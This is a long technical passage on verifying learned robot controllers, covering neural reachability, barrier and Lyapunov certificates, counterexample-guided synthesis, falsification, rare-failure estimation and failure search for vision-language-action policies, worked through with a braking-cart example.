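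The discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, which makes the update a contraction. If the learner stores the values exactly, each update multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. The learner needs only a simulator or recorded moves, not a formula for the dynamics. However, it needs a great many moves, and collecting them on a real robot can be dangerous.

The discount also makes the value too optimistic. Suppose a robot stays 1 m from any obstacle until it reaches a state with value −0.1 m, and no action can prevent this. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its discounted value is positive whenever that state is ten or more steps away. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 keeps the value negative up to 95 steps ahead. Researchers therefore raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which weakens the contraction. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work for high-dimensional problems,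 with a contraction that comes from the discretisation.

The other way trains the network on the equation itself. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin introduced in 2021, draws random states and times, inserts the network's value and derivatives into the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, and adjusts the weights to bring the left-hand side closer to zero. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, give the form of the learned value as

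$$V_\theta(x,t) = l(x) + (T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(x,t),$$

where $\Pi_\theta$ is the network. At the horizon the second term vanishes, so the final condition holds exactly. Training begins near the horizon and gradually moves to earlier times. DeepReach needs the dynamics as formulas, but it doesn't need recorded trajectories.

Borquez and colleagues used it for a rocket with six state variables that had to reach a landing pad within a second. Training a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons took about two hours on one graphics processor. Memory and training time now depend on how complicated the value function is, which is hard to know in advance. Even a low-dimensional problem can be difficult if its value function is complicated.

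Uniform random sampling is inefficient because few samples land near the thin boundary between safe states and states where failure is unavoidable. Dallas and colleagues compute trajectories along that boundary and add them to the training data. They find states where the robot just touches the edge of the allowed region while moving parallel to it, then integrate the equations of optimal control backwards in time from those states. For the cart, the only such state is at rest against the wall. Simulating full braking backwards from that state traces the curve $d = v^2/4$, which is exactly where the value is zero. On a racing car model with eight state variables, the added samples made training converge faster and reduced the failure rate of the resulting safety filter.

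### What learning does to soundness

A learned value function does not prove that a state is safe, because training reduces the average error at sampled points, while a proof needs a bound on the largest error anywhere. Underestimates are only inconvenient, because they label safe states as unsafe, but overestimates are dangerous. If a network overestimates the cart's value by 5 cm, it labels the cart as safe even when it is 2 cm from a crash that no action can prevent.

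One remedy is to bound the error formally. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) proves a limit on how far the network is from satisfying the equation at any point in the region of interest. It then derives one set guaranteed to contain the true reachable set and another guaranteed to lie inside it. For the equation without its outer minimum, a mismatch of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere can shift the value by at most $\varepsilon(T-t)$. Proving such a limit for every point is a network verification problem, so it brings back some of the computation that learning removed.

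Sampling is cheaper and gives a probabilistic bound. Borquez and colleagues checked their rocket network in this way, with a technique called scenario optimisation. A simple version for a safety problem without disturbances works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ random states and record the network's value for each.
2. From each state, simulate the policy that follows the network's best action, and record the closest approach to the unsafe region.
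3. Find the largest amount by which the network's value exceeded the simulated result.
4. From then on, call a state safe only if its learned value is greater than that amount.

With confidence $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N$, the probability that a new state drawn in the same way has a larger overestimate than any in the $N$ simulations is at most $\varepsilon$. For 95% confidence and $\varepsilon = 0.01\%$, this requires 29,956 simulations, regardless of the number of state variables. If the largest overestimate for the cart were 0.1 m, the start at 2.2 m/s would still count as safe, because its value of 0.29 m is greater than 0.1 m.

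The correction depends on the worst sample. If one remote state had an overestimate of 0.3 m, the threshold would rise to 0.3 m everywhere and the same start would no longer qualify. *ConDR* (2026) criticises existing error bounds for inflating the unsafe set in this way. It instead trains the network so that its errors tend to enlarge the unsafe set. This reduces the dangerous errors, but the trained network still needs to be checked.

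The sampled bound also applies only to states drawn from the same distribution as the samples. If the samples are spread evenly over the state space, most lie far from the boundary, where a small error doesn't change whether a state is classified as safe. A racing car driven at its limits stays close to the boundary much of the time, so it could meet dangerous errors far more often than once in 10,000 states. When the game includes a disturbance, the simulations must also use the worst-case disturbance. A network that has learned the wrong value may also produce the wrong disturbance, and the simulated closest approach then looks safer than the true worst case.

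## Certificate functions

Reachability analysis follows the cart through time, either forwards from its starting states or backwards from the wall. A certificate function replaces that calculation with a check at each state. It assigns a number to every state. If we can prove how that number changes from one instant to the next, we can draw conclusions about the whole trajectory.

A suitable number for the cart is the distance from the wall at which the policy will stop it:

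$$B(d,v) = \min(d,\,1.5) - \frac{v^2}{3.2}.$$

While the cart coasts, $\min(d, 1.5)$ stays at 1.5 and the speed does not change, so $B$ is constant. While it brakes, $d$ falls at the rate $v$ and $v$ falls at 1.6 m/s², so $B$ changes at the rate $-v + 2v \cdot 1.6/3.2 = 0$. $B$ therefore always keeps its starting value. If the cart starts 3 m from the wall at any speed up to 2 m/s, that value is at least 0.25 m. Since $d$ is never smaller than $B$, the cart stays at least 0.25 m from the wall for all time, from any of these infinitely many starts.

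### Barrier functions

Most systems have no quantity that stays exactly constant, and a safety proof can manage with less. For a closed loop whose state changes at the rate $\dot{x} = f(x)$, a barrier function is a differentiable function $B$ that meets three conditions:

- $B > 0$ at every starting state.
- $B \leq 0$ at every unsafe state.
- Wherever $B > 0$, its rate of change $\dot{B} = \nabla B \cdot f(x)$ is at least $-\alpha B$, for some fixed $\alpha > 0$.

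The third condition lets $B$ fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero. To see that this is enough, suppose a trajectory from a starting state first reaches $B = 0$ at time $T$. Before then,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(e^{\alpha t} B\right) = e^{\alpha t}\left(\dot{B} + \alpha B\right) \geq 0,$$

so $B(T) \geq e^{-\alpha T} B(0) > 0$, a contradiction. $B$ therefore stays positive, and the trajectory never enters the unsafe region. In discrete time, it is enough that $B(x_{k+1}) > 0$ whenever $B(x_k) > 0$, and the proof is ordinary induction.

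A barrier function can also allow for a policy whose exact output is unknown. Suppose a trained network brakes at between 1.5 and 1.7 m/s². Replacing 3.2 by 3 in the cart's function makes its rate of change $-v + 2va/3$ during braking at rate $a$, which is never negative in that range. The new function therefore certifies every network that brakes in that range, but its guarantee for a 2 m/s start is weaker, at 0.17 m.

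### Lyapunov functions

A Lyapunov function $V$ proves that a system converges to a goal state $x^*$ where it can rest. It acts like energy that the system keeps losing. $V$ must be zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, and $\dot{V} = \nabla V \cdot f(x)$ must be negative everywhere except at the goal. These conditions need to hold only on a closed, bounded region $\{V \leq c\}$.

No trajectory can leave this region, because $V$ would have to rise. Along a trajectory, $V$ falls but never drops below zero, so it approaches some limit $m \geq 0$. If $m$ were positive, the trajectory would stay among states with $m \leq V \leq c$. The largest value of $\dot{V}$ there is negative, so $V$ would fall at no less than a fixed rate and eventually drop below $m$, which is impossible. Therefore $V$ approaches zero, and the trajectory approaches the goal, the only state where $V = 0$. The region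 of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to the goal, and this argument proves that it contains $\{V \leq c\}$.

The goal can also be a set of states, such as all those in which the cart is at rest. For this goal, one can use $V = v\,(1 + \max(d - 1.5,\, 0))$, with $d$ in metres. $V$ is zero exactly when the cart is at rest, and it falls at the rate $v^2$ while the cart coasts and at 1.6 while it brakes. The same calculation holds for a start at 2.2 m/s, even though the model cart then comes to rest on the far side of the wall, so proving convergence does not prove safety.

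Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) point out in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* that the level sets of every Lyapunov function yield a family of barrier functions. A trajectory that starts below a given level stays below it, and is therefore safe if all unsafe states lie above that level.

### Contraction metrics

A robot that follows a moving reference has no fixed goal state, and a contraction metric suits this case. It proves that neighbouring trajectories approach each other. Let $\delta$ be a small gap between two trajectories, which changes at the rate $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $f$. The metric $M(x)$ is a positive definite matrix that measures the squared length of the gap as $\delta^\top M \delta$. The condition at each state is that the matrix

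$$\dot{M} + J^\top M + M J + 2\lambda M$$

is negative definite for some $\lambda > 0$. The squared length then falls at a relative rate of at least $2\lambda$, so the gap shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Dawson and colleagues add that in a contracting system, a bounded disturbance causes only a bounded tracking error.

In the earlier variant of the cart, the network brakes in proportion to speed. Each step multiplies the speed by 0.8, so the gap between any two speeds shrinks by a fifth. Constant braking is safe up to 2.19 m/s, but the speeds do not contract, because two carts keep the same difference in speed until the slower one stops.

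### Certificates for a policy and control certificates

All the certificates so far describe one particular policy. A control certificate makes a weaker claim, that some available action would meet the condition at each state. For a control barrier function, the third condition becomes

$$\max_{u \in U}\; \nabla B \cdot f(x,u) \;\geq\; -\alpha B(x),$$

where $U$ is the set of actions the robot can take. A control Lyapunov function similarly requires that some action makes $V$ fall.

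The cart's value function from the Hamilton-Jacobi analysis, $d - v^2/4$, is a control barrier function because full braking brings its rate of change, $-v + av/2$, to zero. The function is positive at 2.2 m/s and 1.5 m from the wall, yet the policy crashes from there, because the definition requires only that a safe action exists, not that the policy chooses it.

Whether a function is a control barrier function depends on the set $U$ as well as the dynamics. With brakes twice as strong, $d - v^2/8$ would be a control barrier function too. On the real cart it is not one, because it falls at the rate $v/2$ even under full braking.

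A control certificate becomes a guarantee once a mechanism such as a safety filter restricts the robot to actions that meet the certificate's condition. For the cart, the condition allows any braking of at least $2 - 2\alpha B/v$. At 2.2 m/s and 1.5 m from the wall, this minimum is 1.74 m/s² for $\alpha = 1$ per second, so the policy's braking of 1.6 m/s² violates the condition immediately. For $\alpha = 2$ the minimum is 1.47 m/s², and the policy meets the condition until the cart slows to about 1.7 m/s. With a larger $\alpha$, the filter intervenes later and more sharply.

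In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes an alternative in which the learner trains a policy together with a certificate for the closed loop under that policy, so no optimisation over actions is needed at run time. Abate also lists certificates for richer specifications, up to omega-regular ones.

### Learning a certificate

Lyapunov's theory is more than a century old, but for most of that time engineers had to find each function by hand unless the system was linear. For any stable linear system, a standard matrix equation gives a quadratic Lyapunov function. For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation searches for a polynomial certificate, but the computation required grows exponentially with the degree.

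According to Dawson and colleagues, the first proposal to use a neural network dates from 1994, and by 2008 researchers had learned Lyapunov functions for systems with two or three state variables. The idea reached robotics around 2018. In 2019 Chang, Roohi and Gao were the first to train a policy and its Lyapunov function together, and used the SMT solver dReal to check the result.

Most later work follows the same loop, known as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

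1. Draw random states from the region of interest.
2. Train the network to reduce the violation of the certificate conditions at those states.
3. Have a solver look for a state anywhere in the region that violates a condition.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a certificate. If it finds one, add that state to the data and return to step 2.

The training loss in step 2 has the form

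$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \sum_{i} \lambda_i \max\big(c_i(x_j),\, 0\big),$$

where $c_i(x_j)$ is the amount by which state $x_j$ violates condition $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is a weight. Nobody has to label the data, because the conditions themselves supply the target.

We can run the loop on the cart with $B = \min(d, 1.5) - v^2/c$, where $c$ is the only trainable number, for starting speeds up to 2 m/s and $\alpha = 1$. Suppose the first sample has no states near the boundary $B = 0$, and training gives $c = 4$. The solver returns the counterexample $d = 1.1$, $v = 2$, where $B$ is 0.1 and falls at 0.4 per second, four times the permitted rate. Retraining with this state in the data gives $c = 3$. $B$ is now negative at that state, so the condition no longer applies there, and the solver finds no other counterexample. Any $c$ above 2.67 and up to 3.2 would have passed.

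### Why a low loss is not a proof

The loss covers only the sampled states, so it can miss a violation in a tiny region between them, and that violation can still cause a crash. Suppose a trained policy brakes the cart correctly except at speeds between 1.500 and 1.501 m/s, where it does not brake at all. Every cart that starts faster slows down into this band, stops braking and rolls into the wall at 1.5 m/s. If training draws 1,000 speeds at random between 0 and 2 m/s, there is a 61% chance that none falls in the band, in which case the loss for our original $B$ is exactly zero.

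Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found the same gap in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* when they trained controllers and Lyapunov functions for a cart-pole, in which a cart balances a pole. Without the counterexample stage, simulated trajectories converged in every training run, but none of the learned functions passed formal verification, and a gradient-based search found violations in all of them. With the counterexample stage, all the learned functions passed.

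*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) computes the training loss on whole sets instead of points. The method passes the starting set and the unsafe set through the network as zonotopes and penalises the worst value in each enclosure. For the third condition, it covers the boundary $B = 0$ with small zonotopes and bounds the rate of change of $B$ over each one. Because every bound is sound, a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold everywhere, so verification is complete when training ends.

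### Why the final check needs a model

Training needs only recorded transitions or a simulator, because each transition shows how $B$ changes at one state. The solver must cover all states, including unvisited ones, so it needs $f$ as a formula or at least proven bounds on it. Abate describes the learner as using samples and the solver as using full knowledge of the model.

The formula for the dynamics may itself be fitted to data, and the proof is then only as reliable as that fit. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), for example, reports that dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables.

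Without a formula, checking the conditions between samples requires another assumption, commonly a Lipschitz constant for them. This has the same drawbacks as in the sensitivity checks, and Dawson and colleagues add that the constant can be very loose.

Solvers also have trouble near the goal, where a Lyapunov function $V$ and its derivative $\dot{V}$ both approach zero. dReal works with a small numerical tolerance, so it cannot distinguish a slightly negative number from zero. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that the usual result therefore guarantees convergence only outside a neighbourhood of the goal. The magnet study covers this neighbourhood by linearising the system there and checking its eigenvalues. Li and colleagues make the weaker claim that every trajectory enters a small region around the goal and stays in it.

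Even a correct solver cannot establish a guarantee if the conditions it checks omit part of the theorem. A Lyapunov proof assumes that the system can rest at its goal, so the network must output the action that holds it there. Li and colleagues report that the 2019 method by Chang and colleagues mishandles this requirement, and they call its convergence guarantee unsound.

### Results since 2025

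The early solvers could handle only very small networks. Dawson and colleagues cite a method based on mixed-integer programming that was demonstrated with 16 neurons, and say that the computation required typically grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Larger demonstrations from that period, including one with more than 1,000 agents, relied on statistical bounds.

Much of the recent progress comes from tools that researchers first built to test image classifiers. These tools bound a network's output over a region. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) extends these bounds to the network's gradient, which appears in the third condition. The method divides the state space into simplices (triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents) and splits any simplex on which the bounds are inconclusive.

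The new method and dReal were tested on the same four trained networks. Two had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and dReal verified them in 11 and 30 minutes, while the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds. dReal ran out of time on the other two, including one with 512 hidden neurons that the new method verified in 145 seconds. The number of neurons is a poor guide to difficulty, though. On another benchmark, a network with only 128 hidden neurons took the new method 36 minutes and about three million regions.

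Li and colleagues similarly extended α,β-CROWN, the network verifier used in the Hamilton-Jacobi work described earlier. Their results show how quickly the required computation grows with the number of state variables.

| System | State variables | Strongest check passed | Time with α,β-CROWN | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path tracking | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3.8 s | 1.9 minutes |
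| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Proof of convergence | 3.9 s | 10.9 hours |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Proof of convergence | 21 hours | No result |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Proof that trajectories cannot leave one region; search found no counterexample to convergence | 58 hours, for the region only | Not reported |
| Full quadrotor | 12 | More than a million simulated trajectories converged | – | – |

"Convergence" here means reaching the small region around the goal. On the two- and four-variable systems, all five training runs ended in a proof. For the full quadrotor, longer searches often still found states that violated the Lyapunov condition. The learned function is therefore not a certificate, though the million good trajectories are evidence about the controller.

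Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested their set-based loss on 13 systems with two to nine state variables, training ten networks for each. The systems are fixed differential equations with no separate neural policy. Every run produced a valid barrier function, in an average of 19 seconds on the slowest system and about five seconds or less on the others. FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the counterexample loop, succeeded in eight of ten runs on an eight-variable linear system and took 48 seconds, while set-based training took one second. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 systems, including the one that was slowest for set-based training, where FOSSIL took 0.1 seconds.

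Another way to save effort is to give the network a structure that satisfies some conditions automatically. In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026), the architecture guarantees that $V$ is positive away from the goal, so the solver has fewer conditions to check. The paper leaves higher-dimensional systems to future work. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) notes that disturbances make both training and verification much more demanding, because $V$ must decrease under every admissible disturbance.

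*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) certifies by far the largest systems, including a network of 13,659 coupled oscillators, which took 13 minutes and 13,666 simulator queries. The method needs no model, but it assumes that the system is monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers any part of the next state. It also requires that raising the variables of an unsafe state never makes it safe, just as adding cars to a congested road never clears the congestion.

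In this work a low value of $B$ is the safe one. The state space is divided into boxes, and the network for $B$ is itself monotone by design. For each box with lowest corner $\underline{x}$ and highest corner $\overline{x}$, the method checks that

$$B(\underline{x}) \leq \delta \;\Longrightarrow\; B(f(\overline{x})) \leq \delta.$$

Any state $x$ in the box with $B(x) \leq \delta$ has $B(\underline{x}) \leq B(x) \leq \delta$, so $B(f(x)) \leq B(f(\overline{x})) \leq \delta$. Checking two corners is therefore enough for the whole box. On a predator-prey model with two variables, nine samples were enough, whereas a method based on Lipschitz constants used a million. With 50 variables, the Lipschitz method ran out of memory.

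The monotonicity assumption is natural for traffic networks and some biological systems, but a feedback policy can easily break it. For example, we can describe the cart by its speed and its closeness to the wall, so that higher values are worse. If a cart 1.4 m away brakes while one 1.6 m away coasts, the closer cart soon has the lower speed and the order is lost. Alavi and colleagues point out that one can embed any system in a larger monotone one, though a proof for the larger system may fail even when the original is safe. The oscillator example is also favourable because every oscillator has its own control input.

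### When the search finds nothing

If the learning loop runs for a day without producing a certificate, the policy may be unsafe, the network may be too small, or the solver may need another day. Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested networks of different sizes on the same safe nonlinear system. A network with a single linear layer failed in all 40 runs, across four settings of the method. A network with two hidden layers of five neurons succeeded in nine of ten runs at its best setting.

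A solver's counterexample refutes only the candidate certificate, so it doesn't show whether the system is safe either. The counterexample that ruled out $c = 4$ for the cart was a speed of 2 m/s at 1.1 m from the wall. A cart that obeys the starting limit never reaches that state, because its speed at that distance is at most 1.65 m/s.

Some checks reject valid candidates. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that earlier methods for ReLU networks rely either on sufficient conditions, which a valid barrier function may fail, or on a questionable assumption about the derivative at the kinks. The paper gives an exact condition instead. A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, and in every region that the boundary $B = 0$ passes through, the system's motion at the boundary must not point towards lower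 $B$. Violating this condition proves that the candidate is invalid, but not that the policy is unsafe.

Defenders of certificates can cite converse theorems, which state that a system with a given property always has a certificate for it. The proof for safety is short in discrete time. Let $B$ be 1 at every state reachable from the starting set and −1 everywhere else. Then $B$ is 1 at starting states and −1 at unsafe states, because the system is safe. It also stays at 1 after any step from a reachable state, because the next state is reachable too.

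This function is useless in practice, because writing it down requires the reachable set, and it jumps between two values, whereas a trained network varies continuously. Stronger theorems guarantee a more convenient kind of certificate. Stefan Ratschan proved such a theorem in 2018 for differential equations that satisfy a safety property robustly. Alavi and colleagues prove that a safe monotone system with the right kind of unsafe set always has a monotone barrier function. One way to see this is to consider the set of states that lie at or below some reachable state. The system cannot leave this set, because each step preserves the order. The set also contains no unsafe state, because a reachable state at or above an unsafe state would be unsafe too.

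For convergence, Zubov's theorem goes further and describes a function $W$ that gives the exact region of attraction. $W$ is zero at the goal and rises to 1 at the region's edge. One version is

$$W(x) = \tanh\left(\int_0^\infty \|x(t)\|^2\, dt\right),$$

where $x(t)$ is the trajectory from $x$ and the goal is at zero. Take a docking robot whose distance from the dock, in metres, changes at the rate $-x + x^3$. It returns from anywhere less than 1 m away and drifts off from any greater distance. The integral works out to $-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1 - x^2)$, which gives $W = x^2/(2 - x^2)$, and this reaches 1 exactly at 1 m. Li and colleagues use such values, computed from short simulations, as training targets. On the cart-pole, their certified region was about 330 times larger than the best earlier method's.

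Converse theorems therefore justify continuing the search, and Zubov's theorem also helps guide it. None of the theorems above gives the required network size or the solver's running time, so a search that stops without a certificate is inconclusive. To show that a policy is unsafe, one must find a trajectory that starts in the permitted set and violates the requirement.

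## Searching for failures and estimating their frequency

Falsification is the search for such a trajectory. The tester picks a start $x_0$ from the permitted set $I$ and disturbances $w_0, w_1, \ldots$ from their permitted set $W$, and the simulator turns that choice into one trajectory $\tau(x_0, w)$. With STL robustness as the score, the search becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{x_0 \in I,\; w_k \in W}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\, \tau(x_0, w)\big).$$

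The tester doesn't need the exact minimum, because any negative value is already a counterexample.

Falsification searches for a bad trajectory, while verification tries to prove that none exists. One bad trajectory completes the search, and anyone can check it by running the simulator again. A proof has to cover whole sets of trajectories, which requires formulas or proven bounds for both the network and the physics. A falsifier needs only a program that runs the control loop, and that program can include a camera renderer, contact physics and a network with billions of weights.

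*Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2025) describes falsification as sound but not complete, because it can miss faults. "Sound" here means that every reported failure is real, whereas a sound proof tool is one that never verifies a faulty system as correct.

### One round of the search

Every guided falsifier repeats the same three steps: simulate a test, score the trajectory, and use the scores so far to propose the next test. Peltomäki and Porres's algorithm, OGAN, does this with two neural networks:

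1. Run a few random tests and record the robustness of each, rescaled so that a violation scores 0 and everything else scores between 0 and 1.
2. Train the first network to predict the score from the test.
3. Train the second network to turn random noise into tests with a predicted score of 0.
4. Draw candidate tests from the second network until one has a low enough predicted score. At first only a predicted violation will do, but the threshold rises with each candidate drawn.
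5. Simulate that test. If it violates the requirement, stop. Otherwise add the result to the data and return to step 2.

With a fixed probability, the algorithm runs a random test in step 4 instead. In one benchmark, a test consists of the starting roll, pitch and yaw of a simulated fighter jet, and the score depends on the jet's altitude over the next 15 seconds. In another, a test consists of throttle and brake signals for 30 seconds of driving.

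A simple search can find a crash for the cart without using networks. If the cart's starting speed can be anything from 0 to 2.2 m/s, the search starts at 1 m/s, raises the speed by 0.1 m/s, and doubles the step whenever the robustness falls. It tests 1, 1.1, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 m/s (the maximum) and gets robustness values of 1.19, 1.12, 0.97, 0.60 and −0.01 m. The fifth value is negative, so that test is a crash.

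Random testing takes far longer. Only speeds above about 2.191 m/s, the top 0.41% of the range, cause a crash. A hundred random tests have a 66% chance of finding no crash, and it takes about 240 tests on average to find the first one.

### Choosing the next test

Methods differ mainly in how they choose the next test. The comparison below follows *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*.

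| Proposer | How it picks the next test | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Ignores earlier results | Common failures | Needs very many tests when failures are rare |
| Simulated annealing | Changes the current test at random and sometimes accepts a worse one | Scores with many local minima | The space of disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run |
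| Evolutionary algorithm | Combines and mutates the lowest-scoring tests | Very large input spaces | No guarantee of convergence |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a statistical model to the scores and picks a promising test | Slow or noisy simulators | The usual model copes badly with many inputs or many tests |
| Reinforcement learning | Trains an adversary that chooses each disturbance from the current state | Long runs and random environments | Can need many simulations and delicate training |

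Simulated annealing accepts a test that raises the score by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\beta\Delta}$. With $\beta = 10$ per metre, it would accept a test that raises the cart's robustness by 0.1 m about 37% of the time. Accepting some of these tests lets the search leave a shallow local minimum and look for a deeper one.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage over direct optimisation when runs are long. If a gust of wind can have ten strengths at each of 50 steps, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of gusts, and an optimiser searches among them directly. An adversary trained by reinforcement learning instead learns one rule that sets each gust based on the robot's current state. Most versions of this method need to read the simulator's state after each disturbance, which some simulators don't allow.

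All the guided methods depend on the score, which can lead them past a failure. Suppose the cart's starting speed is at most 2 m/s, and a software bug stops the policy from braking when that speed is between 1.500 and 1.501 m/s. Outside that range, robustness falls smoothly as the starting speed rises, reaching 0.25 m at 2 m/s, so a search that follows it downhill ends there and misses the bug. Random sampling hits the bug about once in 2,000 tests.

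When a formula combines a distance in metres with an angle in radians, the variable with the larger numbers can dominate the robustness score. Testers can rescale the variables if they know each one's range. The survey also describes a method that scores each variable separately and learns during the search which score should guide it.

### Any failure, the likeliest failure and the failure rate

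A crash at an unrealistic speed shows that the policy can fail, but it is little evidence of how often the robot will crash. The survey therefore distinguishes between finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

Suppose the cart's starting speeds follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.5 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s. A search that minimises robustness over speeds from 0 to 3 m/s returns 3 m/s, which causes the worst crash in that range. The most likely failure is just above 2.191 m/s, where the probability density is more than a million times higher than at 3 m/s. The failure probability is the area under the curve above 2.191 m/s, about 0.29%.

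To find the likeliest failure, one can change the score once the search has found a violation:

$$c(x) = \begin{cases} \rho(x) & \text{if test } x \text{ satisfies the requirement,} \\ -p(x) & \text{if it violates it,} \end{cases}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability density of the test. Adaptive stress testing does something similar with reinforcement learning. At each step the adversary earns the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose, and it pays a penalty if the run ends without a failure. Logarithms of probabilities add up to the logarithm of their product, so the highest total reward goes to the most probable failing sequence.

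The third task, estimating a probability, takes many runs when failures are rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports that a policy on the Go2, a four-legged robot, fails in about 3.6 of every 10,000 runs. Finding one failure takes about 2,800 random runs on average, and finding 100, enough to estimate the probability with an error of roughly 10%, takes about 280,000. At the same failure rate, 50 runs on a physical robot would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

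Importance sampling reduces this cost. The tester draws tests from a proposal distribution $q$ that favours failures, and then weights each failure by how much less likely it is under the true distribution $p$:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, \mathbf{1}\{x_i \text{ fails}\}.$$

We can test the cart, whose speeds are uniform from 0 to 2.2 m/s, by drawing half of the tests from the whole range and half from the top 0.1 m/s. In that top range, $q$ is 11.5 times as dense as $p$, so each crash counts as 0.087 of a crash. In 1,000 tests we expect about 48 crashes, and $48 \times 0.087 / 1000$ recovers the true rate of roughly 0.4%. The typical error is 14% of that rate. With 1,000 plain random tests we expect only four crashes and a typical error of 49%, so we would need 12 times as many tests to match the weighted estimate's error.

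The ideal proposal would draw only failures, in proportion to their true probability, but constructing it requires knowing the failure probability we are trying to estimate. Practical methods approach it in stages. The cross-entropy method runs a batch of tests, fits a new proposal to the lowest-scoring few per cent, and repeats. Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a sequence of more common ones. For the cart, 18.7% of starts have robustness below 0.5 m, 20.3% of those are below 0.1 m, and 10.9% of those crash. Each share can be estimated from a modest sample, and their product, 0.41%, is the estimated crash probability. For a learned policy, testers can also use failures of earlier versions from the same training run, which fail more often and in related ways, to predict where the finished policy will fail.

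A proposal must be able to produce every kind of failure. If we drew all the cart's tests from the top 0.1 m/s, the estimate would miss a bug at 1.5 m/s. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows this problem on a test function with three failure regions, where one adaptive method never found the third region and its estimate was biased. Spreading a share of the tests over the whole range, as in the cart example and the Go2 study, reduces this risk, but a region that is rare under the true distribution will still receive few tests.

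### When the search finds nothing

Random tests without a failure still support a bound, as in the earlier example of 299 clean runs. A policy with failure rate $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$, so the general bound at 95% confidence is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

and a hundred clean tests support only a failure rate below about 3%. The cart, whose true rate is 0.41%, would earn this bound two times out of three. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* uses a more general inequality that gives only 13.6% for a hundred clean tests, so the choice of formula matters too.

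This bound, like any bound based on sampling, requires independent samples of the conditions the robot will meet. Ten thousand passed tests chosen by an optimiser do not support it, although they may be better at exposing a defect. The bound also does not apply if engineers debug on the same tests. If they fix every failure in a set of 100 tests and rerun that set, a clean result mostly shows that they fixed those failures.

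Coverage measures describe how thoroughly the tests fill the space of possible tests. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that contains no test. Star discrepancy is the largest difference, across regions, between a region's share of the tests and its share of the volume. Both can reveal areas that a search has neglected, but neither depends on the test results.

Tests with good coverage can still miss the cart's crash. Dividing the range from 0 to 2.2 m/s into 100 equal intervals and testing the midpoint of each gives the lowest dispersion possible with 100 tests. In the fastest test, the cart starts at 2.189 m/s and stops 2.6 mm from the wall, so all 100 tests pass.

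Coverage supports a proof only when combined with a bound on how fast robustness can change, as in the sensitivity checks described earlier. Here robustness can change by at most 1.375 m for each 1 m/s, so it could be up to 15 mm lower between tested points than at them. The 2.6 mm margin is therefore too small to rule out a crash.

For long runs, testers often measure coverage of the robot's states instead of the disturbance sequences. The robot may be unable to reach most of those states, so coverage can stay low however long the search continues. One remedy is to stop when coverage stops growing, but a search can stall before it finds an existing failure.

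### Searching for failures of vision-language-action policies

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Testers usually know only whether such a policy completed its task, so they have no graded score to guide the search for failures. *FATE-VLA* (Kanwal, Valle and colleagues, 2026) trains a simple classifier on the tests so far to predict which scenes will cause failures. One version of the method generates random candidate scenes, sorts them by distance from earlier tests, and runs the first one that the classifier predicts will cause a failure.

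The experiments tested four VLA models in simulation on picking up one of seven objects, with 200 scenes per search and ten repeats. The table gives the share of scenes in which the model failed.

| Policy | Random scenes | Scenes chosen only for diversity | Best classifier-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
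| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Spreading the tests out found almost no more failures than random sampling. For GR00T-N1.6, classifier-guided tests found nearly twice as many failures as random tests, but both covered roughly 86% of object positions, so a coverage score would not have distinguished them.

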